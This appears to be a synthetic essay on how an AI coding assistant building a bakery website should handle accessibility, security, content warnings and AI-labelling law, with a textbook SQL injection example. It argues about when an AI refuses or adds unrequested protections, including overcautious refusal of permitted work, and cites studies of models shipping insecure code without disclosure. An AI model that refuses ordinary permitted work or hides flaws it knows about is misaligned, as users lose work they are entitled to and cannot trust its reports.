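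Nobody seems to have tested assistants that withhold pages because of accessibility problems. The nearest evidence comes from software that won't accept an image without alt text, and from a long debate about whether HTML should require software to supply it.

### The HTML5 dispute

A validator is a program that checks whether a page's code follows the HTML standard. While HTML5 was being written, people disagreed about what a validator should do when an image has no `alt` attribute. The hard case was a *generator*, software that writes HTML, such as a photo-sharing site or a program that converts word-processor documents. A generator may have to publish an image with no way to know what it shows.

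The draft standard excused missing alt text on any page with a "generator" tag, which names the software that made the page. In *Correct &lt;img&gt; Conformance Checker Guidance*, Carlson (2010) proposed removing this exception and two others. W3C kept the generator exception in April 2011, as Roselli reported in *Image alt Attributes Not Always Required in HTML5* (2011). Because the tag covers a whole page, the exception also excused photos that somebody could easily have described. Jukka Korpela criticized the exception and wanted alt text to stay compulsory, with an option to switch off the error messages.

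Henri Sivonen, who wrote a validator, thought that reporting missing `alt` attributes as errors would make accessibility worse. In an example from Sivonen (2012), Alice writes a generator that can't determine what its images show, so it leaves the `alt` attribute out. Bob runs its output through a validator, sees an error and tells everyone that Alice's software is bad. Alice can't educate Bob and everyone who listens to him, but she can remove the error by adding `alt=""` to every image. Screen readers then skip the images, which leaves blind readers worse off than before Bob complained. Sivonen (2009) had already pointed out that automatic text such as `alt="image"` would violate the draft of ATAG, so a strict validator would push developers to satisfy one standard by violating another.

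Ian Hickson, who edited HTML for WHATWG, the group that now maintains it, agreed. In WHATWG's *alt="" and the &lt;meta name=generator&gt; exception*, an email from August 2012, Hickson wrote that some generators "sometimes cannot possibly comply" because image recognition wasn't good enough. He proposed a new attribute for them:

`<img src="photo.jpg" generator-unable-to-provide-required-alt="">`

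The name is long on purpose. Hickson hoped that people wouldn't bother to type it, that it would stand out in copied code, and that anyone who searched for it would find the documentation.

Korpela replied that a human employee whose boss says "add these pictures" without explaining them is in the same position as a generator, and that an error is still an error even if nobody could avoid it. Sivonen liked the idea but expected it to fail because the name was much harder to remember than `alt`. One developer told Hickson that the attribute made a generator sound less capable than its rivals, and that `alt="image"` was more appealing. In a 2013 email, Taylor quotes someone who tried the attribute and got two errors from the validator, one for the missing alt text and one for the attribute itself.

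Korpela (2013), in *@generator-unable-to-provide-required-alt, figure with figcaption*, called the reasoning behind the attribute "rather speculative". Hickson answered that Korpela was replying to a developer who felt that very pressure. One developer isn't much evidence of how common the problem is, but the reply does show that developers in Alice's position exist. Hickson had also suggested checking after a year or two whether alt text had improved, but no such follow-up seems to have appeared.

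Both sides were partly right. An error message helps when the person who sees it can write the description, but when that person can only judge someone else's software, the message encourages the developer to hide the problem. A coding agent told to reduce a checker's error count to zero is in Alice's position, and it can fill in the missing attributes much faster than she could.

### What HTML now provides

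WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025) tells generators to get alt text from their users wherever possible. It also covers the cases where they can't:

| What the generator knows | What it should write |
| --- | --- |
| The image is the only thing inside a link | The title or address of the page it links to |
| The image has a caption | The caption, marked up as a caption and not as alt text |
| Nothing, but the image is probably decorative | `alt=""` |
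| Nothing, and the image is probably important | No `alt` attribute, with the long attribute if the developer wishes |

The `generator-unable-to-provide-required-alt` attribute allows a validator to ignore missing alt text, but the page is still invalid and the validator may still report the error. The page also fails WCAG, which has no matching exception. WHATWG justifies the attribute by arguing that false alt text is a worse error than missing alt text, and that validators can't tell false text from real.

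Hickson's reason for it is weaker than it was in 2012, because software can now often identify what an image shows, and raters in a study by Raees and colleagues preferred descriptions written with ChatGPT's help. But a model can't describe a photo that the baker hasn't uploaded.

For maria.jpg, the assistant should leave out both attributes. The error message will reach the baker, who knows who is in the photo and can act on it, or at least the nephew who looks after the page. The long attribute makes more sense for software that has nobody to ask.

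### Filler in compulsory boxes

A rule that checks only whether alt text is present accepts both `alt="image"` and a careful description. A screen reader already announces that there is an image, so with `alt="image"` a blind customer hears "image" twice without learning what it shows.

People who run content systems, the software organisations use to edit their websites, have found that making alt text compulsory doesn't guarantee useful descriptions. In *Automatic alternative text on mages*, a thread on one such system's forum, tsrookie complained that users "just type anything" because the alt text box is compulsory. In Umbraco's *How to enforce alt text on media items*, a developer who had made the box compulsory found that dragging an image into the system bypassed it.

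Decorative images make a strict rule harder to defend. In an exchange with Alexander (2011) in *ALT Text*, David Ashleydale described a system at work that required text for every image, even decorative ones like the bakery's swirl. Letting authors leave the field empty would solve that problem, but authors in a hurry might then skip the images that matter. Developers of Drupal, another content system, had the same worry about adding a checkbox for images that need no text, and one of them called the checkbox "very tempting".

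Alexander suggested showing authors their page with the text in place of the images. An assistant could easily do this for the baker. Someone who sees "Today's prices: image" will understand the problem without an explanation of accessibility.

Filler alt text is common across the web but declining. In 2019, WebAIM found that 16.8% of the home-page images with alt text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image" or a file name. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* puts the figure at 13.4% in WebAIM's 2025 scan and 10.8% in the 2026 scan. The share of images with no `alt` attribute also fell, from 33.6% in 2019 to 18.5% in 2025, so wider use of the attribute doesn't have to bring more filler. However, the scans can't show which sites had compulsory fields, or detect the fluent but wrong text that a language model can now put in any field.

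### Whether blocking publication works

The best data on compulsory alt text come from academic publishing. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, has required alt text for figures since 2014. For *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications* (2022), Chintalapati, Bragg and Wang collected 25,218 papers from CHI and its accessibility counterpart, ASSETS, along with other work by researchers who published there. Of the 19,500 papers their software could convert, 897 (4.6%) had at least one usable description. The share rose slightly in 2014 and further in later years, but stayed below 15%. Much of the text they discarded was only the word "image" or a file path.

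This makes the rule look worse than it was. Many of the papers came from venues without such a rule, and some weren't the final published versions. The filter also excluded anything under 80 characters, so it would have rejected "Maria, the owner, holding a sourdough loaf", which has 42. But when Chintalapati and colleagues looked at 5,000 papers from all fields, they found only one descriptive alt text. Researchers who study how people use computers clearly do better than that, though they might well do so without a rule.

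In *Toward supporting quality alt text in computing publications*, Williams, de Greef and colleagues (2022) examined 300 figures, all from CHI papers published from 2019 to 2021, and found alt text on 81%. A fifth of that text was useless ("Figure 1", for example), so only about 65% of figures had informative alt text. Even with the caption included, only 23% of figures had a description that covered most of what a reader needed. Quality improved each year, but CHI was also giving authors more guidance, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the rule. Williams and colleagues also interviewed eight experienced authors, seven of whom wrote their alt text on the day the paper was due.

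Since 19% of the figures had no alt text, CHI's rule evidently didn't stop papers from appearing without it. Bluesky does block images without alt text, but only for users who turn on that setting, as Accessible Social's *Alt Text on Bluesky* explains. Digital Seams found descriptions on 19.9% of image posts, but it counted posts from users with and without the setting, so the figure doesn't show the block's effect. Comparing the two groups wouldn't show it either, because people who choose the block already want to write descriptions.

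No published study seems to compare similar authors with and without a block and check both how many images they describe and how well. A rough calculation shows what such a study would need to find. Gleason and colleagues' willing Twitter users described about half of their photos, and 83% of a sample of those descriptions were good. So about

0.5 × 0.83 = 0.415

or 41.5% of their photos had a good description. If a block made everyone write something, it would help as long as more than 41.5% of the results were good. If a quarter of the photos never appeared because their owners gave up, the threshold would be 0.415 / 0.75, or 55%. Either seems achievable with willing authors. With people who type anything to get past the box, it may not be.

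Blocking posts that lack alt text can also shut out disabled authors. Writing about Bluesky, eustace points out that dyslexia or arthritis can make alt text very difficult to write, and that the block accepts anything in the field anyway. An assistant that drafts the alt text removes much of this burden, so it has less reason to withhold its output.

In an exchange with Lauke (2021), Laura Carlson defended compulsory alt text boxes as a "teachable moment" for staff. Lauke replied that the general public is different because a website can't train all its users. An employer can insist that its staff learn about alt text, but the baker doesn't work for the assistant's developer and can close the chat.

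### Flashing content

Refusal is much easier to justify when the page could injure someone. Suppose the baker asks for a sale banner that switches between caramel and white five times a second. Flashing like this can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. WCAG criterion 2.3.1 (Level A) prohibits anything on a page from flashing more than three times in any one second, unless the flashes are faint or small enough to fall below set thresholds.

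WCAG defines a flash as a pair of opposite changes in luminance, such as light to dark and back again. Each change must be at least 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the darker colour must have a luminance below 0.8. (Saturated red has its own test.) Caramel has a luminance of 0.366 and white has 1, a difference of 0.634, so the banner's flashes count.

Size matters too. As an estimate for a screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, WCAG uses a rectangle of 341 by 256 pixels, which can be anywhere on the screen. The flashing may fill up to a quarter of it:

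341 × 256 / 4 = 21,824 pixels

A full-width banner 100 pixels high would fill 341 × 100 = 34,100 pixels of the rectangle, so it would fail. A flashing 100-by-100-pixel star would pass, and so would the banner if it flashed only twice a second.

A seizure can't be undone and may leave the customer no time to close the page, whereas a customer who can't read the chalkboard can phone the shop. Even a rare reaction can do serious harm. To use invented numbers, if the banner caused a seizure in one visitor in 4,000, a page with 20,000 visitors would cause about five. The baker loses very little with a slower banner, so the assistant should decline to make the fast one, even if the baker insists, and explain why in a sentence. It can still deliver the rest of the page, with a banner that changes twice a second.

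Context can change whether an assistant should refuse. An engineer who needs a flashing clip to test a seizure-warning tool isn't going to show it to unsuspecting customers, and refusing would delay work that protects people.

### What refusal costs

For lesser harms, the simplest objection is that the baker can use another tool. If that tool ignores alt text, blind customers still won't get the prices, and they may also lose the labelled form and dark text that the first assistant would have supplied.

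If the baker gives up instead, nobody gets a page. Blind customers lose the opening hours and the order form too, though both would have worked for them. For a similar reason, the judges in the Carrefour case ordered repairs but wouldn't suspend the site.

An assistant that refuses can also take over a decision that the law gives to the publisher, such as whether a requirement is a disproportionate burden, and it would do so without having seen the publisher's accounts.

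A web designer can turn down a job without taking the decision away from the client, who can hire someone else. The same is true of an assistant when authors can easily switch to another, but then refusing does little for readers. If a few assistants made most of the world's web pages and all of them refused to make inaccessible ones, authors would have no practical alternative, and refusal would work. But the developers of those assistants would then in effect be setting accessibility rules that nobody had voted on. Refusal therefore becomes harder to justify as it becomes more effective, unless it prevents serious harm.

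### When the baker says "no alt text"

The baker who rules out alt text for the chalkboard has made a decision that affects other people. The assistant has three honest ways to respond. (Adding the text secretly would be a fourth way, but not an honest one.)

| Response | What the baker gets | What blind customers get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | The page, with no hint that anyone will miss the prices | The hours and a working form, but no prices |
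| Comply and object | The same page, plus a sentence about who will miss the prices and an offer to type them out | The same, or the prices too if the baker accepts |
| Refuse | No page | Nothing, or whatever another tool produces |

It is better for the assistant to object once than to comply in silence, much as a tool that follows ATAG warns an author who switches a feature off. The objection takes the baker a few seconds to read and may clear up a misunderstanding. The assistant might write: "I've left it out. Customers who use a screen reader won't get the prices, so would you like them typed under the photo as well?"

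Refusing would help customers more only if the baker then supplied a real description. Some bakers would, but others would leave, or type "bread" to get their page, as people do with compulsory fields. Nobody has measured how many would do each, so an assistant has no good evidence that refusing helps customers on balance, and refusing would certainly frustrate the baker.

The assistant should object because it is reasonable to worry about helping to exclude people, and one could still argue that it should refuse whatever the consequences. But once it has objected, the baker knows that blind customers will miss the prices and can make an informed choice. The page the assistant has written is still useful to those customers in most other ways. Few people would blame a web designer who raised the problem and then built the same page.

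The baker might then say, "My nephew's checker is complaining. Just put 'image' in there." The assistant can decline this part. The word wouldn't help customers, and it would hide the missing description from the nephew, the one person likely to fix it. A real description takes no longer to write, so the assistant can offer one or leave the error for him to see.

The choice is harder if the photo shows a list of allergens. A blind customer with a nut allergy could come to serious harm, which makes the case look more like the flashing banner. But this customer can ask before eating, provided the page doesn't hide the list's existence. The assistant should press the baker to put the allergens on the page as text, and should decline to mark the photo as decorative with `alt=""`. If the baker still says no, the assistant can leave out the `alt` attribute and add a line of text that any customer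 can read or hear: "Please ask us about allergens before you order." The baker can delete that line, but would have to do so knowingly.

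## Security defaults, content warnings and AI labels

Other parts of the bakery page, besides the allergen list, could also hurt someone. The order form collects names and addresses, which a carelessly written database query can leak. The "Our story" section describes the fire that killed Maria's father. The baker also wants a realistic picture of a long queue outside the shop, though no such queue has ever formed. An assistant could write a safer query, add a content warning or label the picture as AI-generated, none of which the baker requested.

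To decide whether the reasoning about accessibility covers these protections, it helps to ask whether there is an agreed standard, whether the protection works, whether it changes what the author says, and whom it burdens. A label on a form field is an easy case. WCAG requires it, it lets blind customers fill in the form, it leaves the baker's words unchanged, and adding it doesn't burden the baker.

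### A query that any visitor can rewrite

Suppose customers can look up their orders by typing an email address. The assistant might build the database query by gluing the customer's text into its own:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")`

This works for an ordinary address. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` into the box, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

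The visitor's first quotation mark ends the email address early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', every row matches, and the visitor gets every customer's order. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the query. The routine fix is a placeholder:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))`

The database now receives the command and the address separately, so it searches for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match. The fix also handles legitimate addresses such as o'brien@example.com, whose apostrophe would have broken the first version.

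A baker who tests the page with a normal address will see no difference between the two. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists SQL injection among the flaws that often occur in working code, so ordinary tests tend to miss them.

In software security, the closest equivalent to WCAG is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. It doesn't set criteria for a program to pass, and avoiding every listed flaw wouldn't prove that a program is secure. But programmers agree that code should prevent SQL injection at least as firmly as they agree that form fields should have labels.

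### How often assistants write secure code

In the best-known early test of AI-generated code, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete 89 programming scenarios. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *GenSIaC* (2025). The researchers designed the scenarios around high-risk flaws, so Copilot's everyday code was probably vulnerable less often.

Newer benchmarks test security by attacking the finished program. In BaxBench, models write complete backend applications, which run on a server and handle a website's data. The benchmark checks that each application works, then tries to break into it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the attacks succeed against around half of the working applications. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar problem with coding agents. In a benchmark called SusVibes, most of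 the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. Models released since these tests may do better, but the results give users no reason to assume that a working program is secure.

A short request probably makes the code less secure. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent, and a prompt like "make me a page for my bakery" is very incomplete.

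Models can find vulnerabilities in code they have just written, but *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that they don't do so before handing it over, so ignorance doesn't fully explain these flaws. In one case the model only added a comment to the code, "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" That is a poor disclosure, since the baker will never open the file. The agents in the 90-site experiment had a similar gap in their checks, testing everything except accessibility.

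Human review is an uncertain safeguard. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. *GenSIaC* describes a milder result from Sandoval and colleagues, who studied 58 computer science students. Those with an assistant wrote code that worked better, and their rate of security bugs was at most 10% higher than that of students without one.

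### When security instructions break features

Asking for secure code seems to help more reliably than asking for accessible code did in Suh and colleagues' experiment. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), security-aware prompts reduced the vulnerability rate for every model tested, by 37% for Qwen3-4B and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. If these are relative reductions, a model that wrote vulnerable programs 50% of the time would still do so about 28% to 32% of the time with these prompts.

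The prompts helped least when the requested feature conflicted with secure practice. In those scenarios regressions, presumably programs that became less secure, reached 19%.

Security instructions can also stop a program from working, as accessibility instructions did with some of the meal planners. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave four open-weight models descriptions of the security flaws relevant to each task. Security improved on average, but fewer programs worked, so the number that were both secure and working changed little.

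Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 programs work and 50 of those are secure. After the model reads about the flaws, only 65 work, but 52 of those are secure. The secure share of working programs has risen from 62.5% to 80%, but the number of secure, working programs has risen by only two. Some researchers measure security without checking whether the code works, which overstates a method's benefit even more. *RESCUE* (2025) points out that code that does nothing always counts as secure.

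The placeholder is still a reasonable fix because it leaves the order lookup working. All of this favors making specific, routine fixes like that one and then testing the feature again, instead of giving an assistant a general order to be careful.

Other security improvements do involve the baker. If the baker writes, "Let people find their order by surname, no passwords," anyone who types "Murphy" can see where the Murphys live, even if the query is written securely. Adding a password would override the baker's instruction, so the assistant could keep the surname search but show only the pick-up time, and explain that it left out the addresses.

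An assistant that finds the unsafe query in the nephew's old code should tell him, even if it has permission to fix it. The hole may have been open for years, and if the assistant fixes it silently, nobody will have a reason to check whether a stranger has already copied the orders. Silently fixing a missing form label doesn't create this problem.

### Trials of content warnings

A customer who has lost a parent might find the story of the fire upsetting, so an assistant could put "Content warning: fire, death of a parent" above it. But content warnings have no standard like WCAG that specifies which subjects need one or how to word it, so the assistant would have to guess who might be upset and by what.

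Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined the results of experiments that compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises the findings:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | More anxiety |
| Distress, fear or anxiety afterwards | 9 | None |
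| Avoiding the material | 5 | None, people viewed it at about the same rate |
| Comprehension | 3 | None |

Memorial University's *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect* also found that warnings had only trivial effects on distress, intrusive thoughts and avoidance in six experiments with students and internet users. The meta-analysis may include some of these experiments, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

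A warning could help by preparing people emotionally or by leading them to skip the story. The trials found no sign that warnings did either, so these results make sense. Someone who reads the warning and then the story still learns about the fire, after a few extra moments of dread. Unlike alt text, which gives a blind customer prices they didn't have, a warning gives most readers only a prediction of how they will feel.

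Most participants in these studies were trauma survivors, the group that warnings are chiefly meant to help. But the studies came mainly from Western, educated and rich societies, according to The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research. Volunteers in an experiment may also be less willing to skip its material than people browsing at home.

The averages could hide a small group that benefits a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning causes every reader one unit of unease and spares each person who skips the story 50 units of distress. The harm and benefit are equal if 2% of readers skip the story because of the warning. An experiment needs many participants to detect a change of two percentage points, so the trials don't rule out such a group, but they do put the burden of proof on those who favor warnings. Bridgland and colleagues advise against using warnings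 as a mental health tool, according to Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a summary of their paper.

### Warnings as a matter of choice

Supporters also argue that warnings help people choose whether to engage with upsetting material, as the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) describes. This defence doesn't depend on warnings reducing distress. On this view, a warning hasn't necessarily failed when a reader sees it and continues. Similarly, most people who read the ingredients on a loaf buy it anyway, but few would remove the list for that reason.

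This defence is reasonable, and the trials on distress can't refute it. But it implies that a good warning should tell readers what they are choosing, as in "Maria's father died in a fire at the shop", instead of predicting a reaction with "This story may upset you". A plain heading such as "The fire, and how we rebuilt" might do this as well as a warning does, without the anxiety, though nobody seems to have compared the two on pages like this one.

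Adding a warning also attributes a judgment to the author, which adding a form label doesn't. The warning would present the death of Maria's father as a hazard, when she may have written the section as a tribute. The assistant can suggest the heading and let her decide. It shouldn't add a warning on its own, because that would change her story for a benefit that researchers have looked for and mostly not found.

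### Visible labels and hidden marks

The picture of the queue raises a different problem, because the baker may not want customers to know that software made it. A *visible label*, such as an "AI" icon in the corner, shows customers this directly. A *hidden mark* is one that only software can read, and it comes in two main forms.

The first form is metadata, a record in the file of which system made the image and when. A digital signature lets software detect whether anyone has altered the record. But the record is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it.

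The second form is a watermark, a pattern within the content itself. In an image, it can be a change to the pixels too slight for people to see. In text, the pattern has to be in the choice of words. In one well-known method, a secret key determines how the vocabulary is split into two halves before each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a word from one of them. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured half. In ordinary writing, about 50% should.

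For a passage of T words with g from the favoured half, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 words are from the favoured half, z is 30 / 7.07, or 4.2. Ordinary writing would score that high less than once in 10,000 passages. With 13 of 20 words, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.3, and ordinary writing would score at least that high about 13% of the time. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable watermark of this kind.

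Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Readers won't be able to notice the watermark, but the company plans to offer a service that detects it. Some people worry that watermarks make AI writing worse, but Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026) says experts reject this claim.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for the *provider* (the company that develops the AI system) and the *deployer* (anyone who uses it, except for personal, non-professional purposes). California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same day, and SB 1000 amended it on 30 September.

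| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Provider | Put machine-readable marks in generated images, audio, video and text |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Visibly or audibly label deepfakes, and label some text on matters of public interest |
| California | Provider | Put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and offer a free tool that reads them |

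Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. It requires both signed metadata and a watermark for most content, according to Orrick's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026). Free-form text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) needs none.

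Much of the bakery page is exempt from the marking duty. The duty doesn't cover source code, so the order form needs no mark. The European Commission's guidelines also exempt alt text, captions and interface labels, as Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* explains. Law firms disagree about AI translations. Stephenson Harwood lists them as exempt, but Orrick says they aren't, so a provider can't yet be sure whether the bakery's Welsh version needs a mark.

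The exemption for short text rests partly on the idea that it carries no risk of deception and that people aren't meant to act on it, according to Paul, Weiss, another law firm. That is true of many captions, but a blind customer does act on "rye £9.50" from the chalkboard. The assistant should therefore still label its reading of the prices as automatic, even though the law doesn't require it.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as realistic AI content that resembles people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The event needn't have happened, as long as it plausibly could have, so a lifelike AI image of customers queuing outside a real bakery probably qualifies. A bakery with six staff is also a deployer, so its owner would have to label the picture despite being exempt from the European Accessibility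 Act. The AI provider's hidden mark isn't enough, because customers must be able to notice the label without special tools.

AI-written text on subjects such as public health or consumer safety also needs a label, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor controls what is published. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review. If the baker publishes an AI-written guide to allergies, clicking "yes" to a draft probably wouldn't be enough. This rule is sensible, given how readily authors approved PowerPoint's descriptions.

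California's original Act required providers to offer users the option of a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the amendment also removed a threshold of one million users, so the law now covers small providers. The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The legislature says in the text of the amendment (CalMatters, 2026) that conflicting visible and hidden information would damage trust.

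Both laws make some allowance for disabled people who use AI to communicate. California has delayed its rules until 2029 for systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and the EU guidelines exempt synthetic voices that don't change the speaker's meaning. Without such an exemption, people who speak through a synthetic voice could have their own words labeled as AI-generated.

### Whether labels help readers

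The Commission wants people to know when content comes from AI so that they can make informed decisions and trust it to the right degree. A hidden mark alone doesn't tell them this. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless they, or the app they are using, run a detector. Under the code, providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to experts such as researchers and journalists, because the results are less reliable.

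Visible labels are slightly better supported by evidence. In user tests of the EU's icons, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand, according to Freshfields' *The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The tests established that people can notice and understand a label, but not that customers who see one judge a bakery more accurately.

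Suppose the baker says, "Make the queue look real, and don't put an AI label on it." The baker can't refuse the hidden mark, because the provider is responsible for adding it. The visible label is the baker's own duty, so an assistant working for an EU business should include one and explain why. Even where no law applies, an assistant should refuse to leave the label off this picture, because a fake queue misleads customers about the shop's popularity, much like the invented reviews for "The Schu". The baker could avoid the problem by using a drawing, which nobody would mistake for a photograph, or a real photo from a busy Saturday.

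### What made accessibility a good case

| | Accessibility | Security | Content warnings | AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an agreed standard? | Yes, WCAG | Partly: known flaws with routine fixes | No | Yes: laws and a voluntary code |
| Does it work? | Yes, if the code and facts are right | Yes for known flaws, but broad instructions can break features | Not at reducing distress; they may support choice | Software can find hidden marks; the effect on readers is unclear |
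| Does it change what the author says? | Form labels don't, alt text does | Rarely | Yes | Visible labels do, hidden marks don't |
| Who bears the cost? | The author, usually a little | Mostly the tool, unless a feature has to change | Every reader, and an author whose work now seems hazardous | Providers, and authors who would rather not tell |

WCAG makes accessibility easier to discuss, but a standard helps readers only if the protection it describes works. Even if assistants perfectly followed detailed rules for content warnings, the warnings would not make readers calmer.

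The strongest reason to connect a form label without asking is that it helps the customer and doesn't change the baker's message. The same is true of the database placeholder, so an assistant should use it by default. The placeholder is an even easier case in one respect, because a leak would hurt the baker as well as the customers. Alt text belongs to the same standard as the form label but is more like a content warning, since both add words that readers will attribute to the author. Unlike a content warning, the right alt text demonstrably helps a blind customer, so it is worth taking up the baker's time to get it.

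A legal duty to label forms rarely conflicts with what a shop owner wants, but the baker has a real reason to want no label on the fake queue, and the law overrides that wish. An assistant can follow such a law without pretending that the baker agrees with it.
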